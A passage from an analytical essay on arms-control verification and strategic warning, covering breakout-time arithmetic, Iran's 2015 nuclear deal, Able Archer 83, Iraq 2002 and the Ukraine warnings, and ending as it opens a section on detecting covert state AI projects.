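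There is a serious argument that the paper overrates the danger from new technology. It cites the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to use new tools in their nuclear programmes, as they struggled with earlier hardware that demanded practical skill and competent organisations. The paper replies that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. That may be true of design work, but Iraq needed years to build and run its magnets, and software would have shortened only part of that effort.

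Their advice about timing depends less on the exact numbers. They find that when concealment is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. Governments have usually waited for a failure instead. The Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors photographed the magnets near Fallujah, and about fifteen years after Iraq began working on them.

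## How much warning is enough

Iraq's enrichment programme stayed hidden for about nine years, but Iraq still had no bomb when war and inspectors exposed it. At Suez in 1970, Israel noticed Egypt's violation within hours, and Egypt went on adding missile sites for two months. Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the rival still needs and how quickly the observer can act. The condition is:

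time to detect + time to assess + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

Time starts running out when the breakout begins, so any delay in noticing it leaves less time to respond. The response must begin early enough to take effect before the rival has its decisive capability, whether that is a bomb, a missile force or, in a covert AI project, a trained system.

Suppose a breakout takes 12 months. One government has excellent satellites and notices after a month. Its analysts take three months to agree on what they are seeing, its ministers take six to decide what to do, and the response takes four to work, for a total of 14 months, which is too late. A second government notices only after four months, but it needs two months to assess the evidence, one to decide and the same four to respond, so it finishes in 11. Better satellites would not be enough for the first government,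 because even if it noticed on the first day, it would still finish a month late.

A slower breakout can make up for poor detection. Suppose an observer has a 10% chance each month of noticing the preparations, and then needs seven months to assess, decide and respond. If the breakout takes 12 months, the observer has to notice within the first five, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table compares three ways of improving that probability.

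| Change | Months left for detection | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5 | 41% |
| **Assessment and decision take three months less** | 8 | 57% |
| **The monthly chance of noticing doubles to 20%** | 5 | 67% |
| **The breakout takes 24 months instead of 12** | 17 | 83% |

Slowing the breakout helps most here because every month it adds is another month for detection. The ranking of the measures could change with other numbers, and none of them helps a government that detects a breakout but doesn't respond.

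### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials used a version of this condition to judge treaties. They called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, in time for an effective response. *The politics of verification*, Allan Krass's 1985 chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives this definition. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind" because any cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time, while anything small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk.

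Brown's argument holds only if the largest violation that can stay hidden is smaller than the smallest one that matters. He could reasonably assume this in 1979, when both sides had thousands of nuclear weapons and a few more would have changed little.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted fewer ambiguous situations and treaties that covered things satellites could not check. SIPRI thought the new word was mostly a way of breaking with earlier presidents. The definitions that followed support this view. In 1988 Paul Nitze, Reagan's veteran arms control adviser, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could discover a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and keep the other side from benefiting. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*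 (Woolf 2011), a report for Congress, describes the American standard in almost the same way.

Nitze's wording is stricter in one respect, because a government fails his test if it detects a breach in time to impose sanctions but too late to stop the violator from benefiting.

Critics thought the whole approach tolerated too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had not been deterred and had often been militarily significant, citing the new SS-25 missile among other examples. Critics also cited the Krasnoyarsk radar. The prospect of discovery had not deterred Moscow from building it, but the United States found it in time to respond.

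Some critics wanted to detect every breach, however small, for two good reasons. How carefully a state follows minor rules is some evidence of whether it will keep the major ones, and a rival may commit a small violation to see whether anyone objects. But a monitoring system sensitive enough to catch everything also raises more false alarms. If observers check 1,000 lawful events a year and wrongly suspect 1% of them, they have ten false alarms to investigate. If they lower the threshold and wrongly suspect 5%, they have 50, and a real violation may be harder to pick out.

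Others wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating at all. The analyst Amrom Katz liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband said he had been adequately faithful. Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative. In arms control, the alternative was no treaty, which would have left the Soviet Union free to build the same weapons legally.

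### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test-ban talks show how hard it is to derive a standard from technical facts alone. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Moscow offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

According to SIPRI, the United States first wanted the right to inspect every unidentified tremor, then a fixed share, then 20 a year. Under President Kennedy it lowered its demand to between 10 and 20, then to eight, then to seven, with a fallback of six that it never revealed. The Soviet Union raised its offer from none to three and refused to go higher. The United States insisted throughout that the number was a technical question, while the Soviet Union called it political. A growing number of American experts thought that three would be enough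 to deter cheating.

A calculation shows how much the science could settle. Suppose seismologists can narrow a year's tremors to 20 suspicious ones, inspectors pick at random which of these to visit, and a visit to the right place always finds proof.

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 15% | 35% |
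| **Five** | 60% | 92% |

How many of the inspections in the table are enough depends on the chance of detection a government requires. SIPRI notes that a government concerned with its own safety might demand 90%, while one concerned with deterrence might settle for 30%. Meeting the 90% standard would take seven inspections, and even then only a series of tests would be covered. Three inspections would meet the 30% standard against a series but not against a single test. The choice also depends on whether a single test would gain the Soviet Union anything important.

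*The Politics of Verification*, Nancy Gallagher's history of test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, argues that such choices are political. In Daley's summary, technical facts limit the reasonable answers, because instruments have detection limits, evasion has costs and false alarms have measurable rates. Within those limits, politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

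People arguing over a treaty can also exploit uncertainty about verification. A state can muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how easily a state could find suitable rock, dig the cavity and keep the radioactive gas in. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheating state would manage all of this, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen if the state were caught. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, argues that opponents of a later test ban went further by misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw. According to the article, the real obstacle was that several administrations wanted to go on testing.

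The United States' falling demand for inspections fits Gallagher's argument but isn't conclusive, because improvements in monitoring gave it some technical grounds for asking for fewer. The secret fallback of six is better evidence, since negotiators who believed seven were technically necessary would have had no reason to prepare a lower figure.

### When military analysis gives an answer

SIPRI's *Conclusion* to the same book holds that the only workable standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Planners can estimate how many extra missiles an attacker would need to destroy the other side's bombers on the ground, or how long a factory would take to make them. A violation well below that number can wait, but one above it needs a prompt response regardless of what politicians would prefer.

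But planners have to know what the forces are for. If nuclear weapons serve only to deter a nuclear attack, a state whose weapons would survive such an attack can tolerate quite a large violation. If a small advantage in numbers also lets a state intimidate its rivals, a much smaller violation matters. SIPRI concedes that disputes about verification are often really disputes about the purpose of the forces, and that any standard is to some extent negotiable. The reply to Gallagher therefore only partly succeeds, because military analysis can set a threshold once a government has chosen its strategy, but that choice is political.

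Even a sensible threshold can be impossible to defend in public. One proposal for a ban on making more nuclear explosive material would have counted verification as adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. The proposal tolerated up to 1% a year, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or a tonne of plutonium. SIPRI estimated that 1% of the stockpile could make at least 1,000 bombs. The IAEA assumes more material per bomb, which would lower the figure to a few hundred, but that would have sounded little better. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

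Analysts can also misjudge what a rival values. In 1976 the US arms control agency admitted that the Biological Weapons Convention was difficult to verify, but thought it acceptable, partly because the weapons were of doubtful use and would not affect the balance between nuclear powers. The Soviet Union was expanding its secret programme at the time, so it evidently saw more use in them. The agency was at least open about the weakness. According to a 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal, officials should say when effective verification is out of reach, and may still pursue the treaty if it serves the national interest.

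### Ten hidden weapons

How large a violation must be to matter depends heavily on how many weapons the treaty allows. Ten hidden weapons add 0.2% to an arsenal of 5,000 but 20% to an arsenal of 50. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that inspection would have to increase as arsenals shrank.

The difference is greater after an attack. Suppose a surprise strike destroys 90% of the victim's weapons. With a limit of 5,000, the victim still has 500, and the attacker's ten hidden weapons hardly matter. If the limit is 50, the victim has only five left, half as many as the attacker has hidden. A lower limit also leaves inspectors less room for error. If they can count an arsenal of 5,000 to within 1%, they may be wrong by 50 weapons, as many as the lower limit allows in total.

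SIPRI does not accept that Wiesner's argument holds in general. By his reasoning, governments should have worried less about verification as arsenals grew after 1961, but they became more demanding. He also assumed that distrust would stay the same throughout disarmament, whereas two states that had given up most of their weapons would probably trust each other more.

These are fair objections to Wiesner's forecast of how much inspection governments will ask for, but they don't change what ten weapons could do to a state that has only 50. A state preparing a surprise move wants its rival to become more trusting, so increased trust is a poor substitute for inspection when weapon limits are lowest.

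### Iran's breakout time under the 2015 agreement

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials judged the agreement largely by one figure, a breakout time of about 12 months. "Breakout" had a narrower meaning than usual in this debate, covering only the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, not the time needed to build it.

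Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) compares the factors in the calculation to a set of sliders. More centrifuges, better centrifuges, a bigger stock of uranium or a more highly enriched stock will each shorten the time, and negotiators can trade one against another. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). According to the Washington Institute, an American research group, a bomb's worth takes about 5,000 SWU if Iran starts with natural uranium. The simplest version of the calculation is therefore:

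breakout time in years = 5,000 / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

| Case | Centrifuges | SWU each per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working machines before the agreement** | 9,000 | 1.0 | 6.7 months |
| **2015 limit, higher US estimate** | 5,060 | 1.0 | 11.9 months |
| **2015 limit, lower US estimate** | 5,060 | 0.9 | 13.2 months |
| **2015 limit, Iranian estimate** | 5,060 | 0.66 | 18.0 months |

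The efficiency figures for the 2015 limit come from another analysis by the Washington Institute. The formula leaves out any uranium that Iran has already enriched, which would shorten the time, and breakdowns and delays, which would lengthen it.

Iran's stock of enriched uranium made a large difference to its breakout time. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts that time at only two to three months just before the 2013 interim deal, when Iran had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The 2015 agreement limited Iran to 300 kg of gas enriched to no more than 3.67%.

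Whether a 12-month breakout time was enough depended on how long detection and response would take. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) argued that inspectors could conceivably detect a breakout unless it took only three or four months or Iran carried it out in secret. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* started from the time other powers would need to respond and assumed a danger point of about four weeks. By either figure, 12 months left a comfortable margin at the sites inspectors were watching.

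Critics replied that Iran could shorten the 12 months once a breakout had begun. The agreement left Iran's surplus centrifuges in storage at Natanz, its main enrichment site. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, published an estimate that Iran could reinstall them within 45 days and, with all 15,000 first-generation machines running, would then need three months or less to finish. On those figures, the breakout would take about four and a half months. But inspectors would see the machines leaving storage, so Iran would lose secrecy at the start.

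Destroying Iran's spare machines would have slowed an open breakout but made a secret one harder to detect. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argued that it would be a serious mistake, because Iran would then demand factories to make replacements for machines that broke down, and this lawful production would hide the signs of a secret plant.

### What the 12 months left out

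Once Iran had the uranium, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the bomb and fit it to a missile. Former American officials told reporters that this might take about a year. According to an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020, Iran would need six months to produce the material but two years to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association therefore argues that the breakout figure makes the danger look more immediate than it is, and can encourage a premature military strike. It adds that Iran would be unlikely to risk everything on a single untested bomb, and that making several would take longer.

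The extra year is useful only for some responses, such as diplomacy and sanctions, which could continue throughout it. A government planning to bomb the enrichment plants would need to do so before Iran moved the material to a small workshop, so its deadline is the narrower figure.

The 12-month estimate was also based on Iran using its declared plants. A secret plant would have fewer machines and so take longer, but inspectors might not notice it. A plant with 1,000 centrifuges, each providing 1 SWU a year, would need five years to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. With enough uranium already enriched to 20%, it would need six months, because only about 10% of the work would remain. The limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium therefore slowed a secret breakout as well as an open one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched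 Uranium Stocks* describes simulations that included a secret plant with more advanced centrifuges, which would be faster still.

A short breakout time does not show that a state has decided to build a bomb. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits, and by June 2020 its estimated breakout time had fallen to three to six months. But Iran told the inspectors about each step beforehand, and the State Department judged that Iran was not working on a weapon.

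None of these figures can be used for Iran's programme today. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks badly damaged the main enrichment plants. Inspectors then lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer confirm where the uranium was. The strikes of February 2026 added to the uncertainty.

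Without a reliable count of Iran's uranium and working centrifuges, an analyst has to guess at both to estimate how long Iran would need to produce weapons-grade uranium. If Iran can still reach its 60% uranium, well over 90% of the enrichment work is already done, and a small hidden plant could finish it quickly. If that uranium is buried or ruined, Iran may have to start again with whatever centrifuges have survived. The work could therefore take anywhere from weeks to years, and any single figure would mostly reflect its author's assumptions.

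### Making breakout slower or less rewarding

Governments can also gain time without detecting anything sooner. Daley recalls that in 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. A state that treats a treaty as part of its strategy can choose its own forces to reduce what a rival would gain by breaking the treaty.

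Dispersing forces is the simplest way to make a breakout take longer. Suppose a state keeps 100 bombers at four bases. Its rival can secretly build one missile a month, and each missile has an 80% chance of destroying a base. After four months the rival could expect to destroy 80 bombers. If the state spreads the bombers evenly over 20 bases, the rival needs 20 missiles to do the same damage, which takes 20 months instead of four. Twenty hidden missiles are also easier to find than four.

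A country that keeps its own capabilities in reserve can respond faster, so it needs less warning. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States needed months to prepare its own atmospheric series. Before the Senate approved the test-ban treaty of 1963, the Kennedy administration promised to keep its facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. With those facilities ready, Moscow would have gained a much shorter lead from a second surprise.

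Defences raise the number of weapons an attacker needs. If interceptors stop half of the missiles in the bomber example, the rival has to build twice as many. Negotiators can also slow a breakout by banning an early, visible step. SIPRI recommends banning flight tests of new weapons because tests are much easier to detect than finished weapons in storage, and few states would rely on a missile that had never flown for a surprise attack.

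All of these measures can alarm the other side. Missiles that move around to survive an attack are harder to count, and a state with good defences may feel safer striking first. A reserve kept for a quick response can also be used for a quick breakout. Iran's stored centrifuges gave it a way to restart enrichment if Washington abandoned the agreement, as it did in 2018, but they were also critics' main reason for doubting the 12-month breakout estimate.

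## From warning to action

A government can detect a violation in time and still not respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, raised this problem in his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" Diplomats were then negotiating a nuclear test ban, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé thought the debate neglected what would happen after someone detected one.

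### Why detection alone does not deter

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study that preceded the article, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A state may therefore cheat even if it expects the other side to notice. According to the article, it only has to believe that it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

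*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) explains why Iklé doubted that the injured side would respond firmly. The injured government may have long-term policies that seem to matter more than punishing one violation. In 1970, for example, Washington feared that accusing Egypt would end a peace initiative. People around the world soon forget a violation. Sanctions deter cautious violators more than bold ones, and are hard to sustain. International organisations can help keep up the pressure, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses.

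He also distinguished between restorative and punitive military responses. A restorative response puts the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement, for instance by resuming its own nuclear tests. This is a weak deterrent, because the violator can gain by escaping detection and loses nothing if caught. A punitive response adds a lasting build-up that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. But the injured side then has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and the violator may doubt that it will follow through.

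In an invented example, a successful breach is worth 10 to the violator, and the other side has a 90% chance of detecting it. If a detected violator only has to undo the breach, it still gains 10 one time in ten, so cheating is worth 1 on average. If every detected breach were also punished, a penalty that caused the violator a loss of just over 1.1 would make cheating unprofitable. But if the injured side acts on only one detected breach in three, and the violator keeps the gain from the others, the chance of punishment falls to 30% and the loss has to be more than 23.

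*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines the responses to violations by Germany after 1919, the Soviet Union at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. It concludes that the most important factor may be how much each side cares about the outcome. Germany wanted to restore its power, whereas by 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty. North Korea's leaders believed their regime was at stake, while Washington moved from threats to inducements.

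Only the radar case ended in restored compliance without a war. For more than six years, the United States accepted nothing less than the radar's dismantling. Its allies doubted that the violation was serious, but the treaty had only two parties, so the United States did not need their agreement. Koch and colleagues concede that Moscow might have held out longer without the change of leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev.

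The study covers only cases in which a state had cheated, so it can't show how often the prospect of a response has prevented cheating. Its main advice is still sensible: governments should decide before signing an agreement which violations are likely and how they would respond. Predicting violations is harder than it sounds. In 1972, American officials thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely because the United States would almost certainly detect it.

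By 2001 many treaties had dozens of parties, and Roberts noticed that states cared much less about violations far from home. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Restoration wasn't always possible either, since the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to build new ones just because Russia had kept some. Governments that didn't want to punish a violator could also dispute the American evidence, which was easier than refusing outright.

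### How sure a government needs to be

A government can err by acting on a warning or by waiting. If it misses real preparations, it may lose much of its army in the first hours of an attack. Acting on a false alarm costs money and disrupts the economy, and may also frighten the rival into preparing for war or wreck an agreement that the rival was keeping.

How sure the government needs to be depends on the action it is considering. The costs in this table are invented, and each includes the response and any damage from an attack.

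| Response | Cost if an attack comes | Cost if no attack comes | Best choice when the chance of attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 100 | 0 | Below 2% |
| **Quietly raise readiness** | 60 | 1 | 2% to 9% |
| **Mobilise the reserves** | 20 | 5 | 9% to 90% |
| **Strike first** | 10 | 100 | Above 90% |

The 9% comes from comparing two rows. If an attack comes, mobilising saves 40 compared with quietly raising readiness. If no attack comes, it costs 4 more. With *p* as the chance of attack, the two choices are equally good when:

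40*p* = 4(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of 1 in 11, or 9%. A government that mobilised every time the chance was exactly 9% would be wrong ten times out of eleven, but under these assumptions it would still be right to mobilise. A government that has never had a false alarm may be waiting for too much certainty.

If the loss from mobilising for nothing were 15 instead of 5, the threshold for mobilising would rise from 9% to 26%. If mobilising prevented twice as much loss when an attack came, the threshold would fall to about 5%. Striking first requires the most certainty because a government that strikes by mistake starts a war nobody else was planning.

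Repeated alerts make leaders less willing to act, and up to a point this is reasonable. Suppose a leader thinks the warning service is equally likely to be good, meaning half its warnings come true, or poor, meaning one in ten do. The first warning then means a 30% chance of attack. If no attack comes, the service looks more likely to be poor, so the next warning means a 24% chance. After three false alarms, a warning means a 16% chance.

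With a threshold of 26%, the leader would mobilise after the first warning but not after the second. Something like this happened in Israel between the alert of May 1973 and the October war. With a threshold of 9%, the leader should mobilise every time, because even a poor service is right 10% of the time. The best protection against losing belief in warnings is therefore a response cheap enough to repeat.

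### RYAN and the Able Archer exercise

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began a joint programme to look for the preparations. They called it RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Its instructions were to watch for lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, unusual activity at blood-donor centres, and signs that the authorities had alerted church leaders and bankers. These instructions became public through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

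Some of these indicators were reasonable, and blood collection was on American lists too. But officials also work late because of a budget or a crisis elsewhere, so lit windows have a likelihood ratio close to 1. According to Gordievsky, he and his colleagues did not expect an attack, but they reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. If officers report busy evenings but not quiet ones, the evidence can only grow more alarming.

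A 1990 review by an advisory board to the US president also describes a Soviet computer model built on about 40,000 weighted items. The model scored the Soviet Union's overall strength relative to that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45, and analysts in Moscow considered 40 dangerous. But the score measured Soviet weakness, which is poor evidence of whether Washington intended to attack.

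From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated a move to the highest alert. Two months earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Gordievsky said that during the exercise KGB headquarters wrongly told its offices that American bases had gone on alert. The Soviet air force raised the readiness of some units in East Germany and Poland, including aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons.

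People still disagree about how alarmed Moscow was. American intelligence judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, but the 1990 review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, drawing on archives from the former Soviet bloc, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Moscow knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was not yet fully working. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, one of the most senior Soviet officers at the time, later said he did not remember Able Archer.

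The alert of the air units is good evidence that Soviet commanders took precautions, but there is much less evidence that the leadership expected an attack within hours or considered striking first. The more alarming accounts depend heavily on Gordievsky, who knew what Moscow was asking its London office but not what the Politburo was thinking. A limited alert is also a reasonable response to a small chance of attack, as in the second row of the table.

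The greater danger was that each side would respond to the other's precautions. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert. If his commander had raised it, Soviet observers would have had a real indicator to report. The 1990 review praised the decision but called it ill-informed, because Perroots did not know how worried Moscow might be.

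### Iraq in 2002–03

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, all of which the 1991 ceasefire terms prohibited. Britain had published a dossier with similar claims a month earlier. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and their search teams found no stockpiles. Koch and colleagues note that Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 war.

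Iraq had given analysts good reasons for suspicion. It had lied in its declarations and destroyed weapons without letting inspectors watch, so the inspectors could not account for large quantities of munitions and chemical agent. Many analysts took this gap in the records as evidence of hidden stocks, although secret destruction would leave the same gap.

The direct evidence was weak. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories, and American analysts relied on it though they could not question him themselves. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets. In 2005 a presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. An official British review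 in 2004 found that the dossier had left out warnings about how limited the evidence was.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no chemical or biological stockpiles. If the searches had any chance of finding hidden stockpiles, finding none was evidence that none existed, though American officials tended to attribute the result to skilful concealment. Suppose an analyst began 90% sure that the weapons existed, and that each round of searches had a 30% chance of finding them if they did. The analyst should have been about 76% sure after three rounds that found nothing, and 51% sure after six.

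In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis defends part of the judgement. He thinks active weapons programmes were the most plausible explanation of the evidence, and that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion. That seems right, but a probable weapons programme may justify more inspections without justifying an invasion. With the costs in the table, a government that is 76% sure should not strike first. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration thought missing a real threat would do far more harm. If striking first lowered the cost by 100 rather than 10 compared with mobilising, the threshold for striking would fall from 90% to 49%.

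Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence on the Middle East at the time, argues that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used the intelligence to justify it. If so, a more careful estimate might not have prevented the invasion, but it would have done less damage to the credibility of later American warnings.

### The warning about Ukraine

Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and in the winter of 2021–22 the Minsk ceasefire still formally applied in eastern Ukraine. Russia denied any plan to invade. In *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, Abdalla, Davies and colleagues (2022) call the Western warning of an invasion a "resounding and instructive success".

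British officials became more worried when important units and large stocks of ammunition stayed in Belarus after Zapad-21, a Russian exercise in September 2021. Satellite images later showed that support units an invasion would need had arrived. By December American officials had counted 70,000 troops and expected as many as 175,000, enough for an offensive early in 2022. The movement of medical supplies, including blood, added to their concern.

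Washington also had sources that satellites couldn't replace. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies and Zelensky of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) reproduces remarks from the *Washington Post* in which Avril Haines, the head of American intelligence, described sharp increases in Russian funding for military operations and reserve forces. Russia made these increases while its pandemic response was short of money, and they helped distinguish the build-up from the one in April 2021, which ended without an attack. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour needs visible troops, but has less reason to fund reserves secretly.

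American officials distinguished preparation for an invasion from a decision to invade. In December they said that President Putin had not yet decided, and President Biden did not say he was convinced an attack would come until about a week before it did. The dates they predicted were less reliable. Officials had thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies it could come on 16 February.

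Beginning in December, the United States and Britain published much of what they knew. *Operation Overshare* (2022), a critical article in Harper's, recounts that officials gave the *Washington Post* satellite photographs of Russian forces moving towards Ukraine. In January the United States accused Russian intelligence of recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. In February Britain's defence ministry published a map of likely invasion routes, which proved accurate.

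Many allies remained unconvinced by the warning of a full-scale war. LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), which summarises the *Washington Post*'s interviews with more than three dozen officials, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded it. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Road to War* (2022), which quotes the same investigation, recounts that France and Germany still distrusted American intelligence because of its errors over Iraq and Kabul.

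France had other reasons besides distrust. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of its armed forces, said French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but they wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh it as they did and be deterred. French military intelligence did not accept that an attack was imminent until the evening before it. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

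An intelligence adviser close to President Zelensky believed until the last day that Putin was bluffing. According to Abdalla and colleagues, Ukrainian officials were watching for Russia to order certain tactical preparations that they thought any sensible invader would make, but Russia never made them. The officials also expected the main attack in the east and regarded the forces north of Kyiv as a diversion. Zelensky had a further reason to play down the danger, because talk of war was hurting the economy. An official can believe a warning and still have to avoid causing panic, so his public statements are not a reliable guide to what he thinks.

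The warning gave Britain and the United States time to send anti-tank weapons, train Ukrainian troops and prepare sanctions with their allies, but it did not prevent the invasion. Biden had threatened severe economic penalties but had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, and Putin evidently thought he could absorb the penalties. Iklé had described this situation in 1961, when he expected sanctions to have little effect on a bold violator. The warning also did not fully prepare Kyiv. Ukraine began calling up reservists only two days before the attack, and Russian forces north of the capital initially outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one.

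The Intercept (2022) reports that American analysts also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two. The United States therefore secretly withdrew some of its intelligence personnel from Ukraine, and the CIA planned to support an insurgency after a Russian victory.

Abdalla and colleagues don't think it is fair to call the forecast of a quick Ukrainian defeat an intelligence failure, because a forecast can prompt the help that proves it wrong. This defence would be stronger for a forecast made months earlier. By late February analysts knew about most of the help that had arrived, and they still expected Ukraine to lose quickly. They had counted Russia's forces accurately but misjudged how well either side would fight.

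### Whether to publish the evidence

Officials called the publication of intelligence on Ukraine "prebuttal", because it answered Russian claims before Russia had made them. Publication can make a deception useless, since a staged attack is less likely to convince people who have already heard that a state plans to stage one on its own side. Publication also gives allied governments something to show their voters. Harrington (2022), in an article for Project Syndicate, praises the disclosures about Ukraine and wants American intelligence to make more such disclosures.

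Publishing intelligence may also reveal how a government obtained it, and the rival can then close off the source. Deciding whether to publish resembles Axelrod's problem of when to use a double agent, since a government may get to use a well-placed source in public only once. A possible invasion is important enough to justify losing the source. Publishing satellite images is less risky, because the rival already knows that satellites are watching and private companies sell similar pictures. But images could show only the build-up, and the doubters in Paris and Berlin were unsure of Putin's intentions. The best evidence of his intentions was also the most damaging for Washington to reveal.

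Governments may also publish claims they can't support. On 3 February 2022 the United States said that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. When a State Department spokesman offered no evidence, a reporter replied that he remembered the claims about Iraq's weapons. No such video appeared. The announcement may have stopped it, Russia may have dropped the plan for other reasons, or Russia may never have settled on the plan. Outsiders can't tell which.

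If a rival delays or cancels its attack, the published forecast will look wrong even if it was right at the time. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that critics had used the fear of crying wolf to mock the warnings before the invasion of Ukraine. Putin could have embarrassed Washington by keeping his army in place until the summer. A forecast of what the rival's forces are ready to do is harder to discredit than one that names the day of the attack. The Estonian intelligence service took the safer course in its public report of February 2022, writing that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of the month and would then need only a political decision.

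Abdalla and colleagues support prebuttal but worry about how officials used it after it succeeded. Officials later released assessments in which they had only low or medium confidence, and one official said the intelligence didn't have to be "solid" as long as Washington spoke before Putin acted. Releasing such assessments could erode the trust that the accurate warnings had earned. A government can reduce this risk by stating its confidence each time, though fewer allies will act on a warning marked "low confidence."

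## Detecting a covert AI project under an agreement between states

A covert AI project is AI development that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement forbidding or limiting it. Methods for detecting one are mostly proposals, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement in force that limits AI development. By December 2026 they had held talks, promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and reached an oral understanding about military AI. The American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China is the nearest thing to a real test of these methods.

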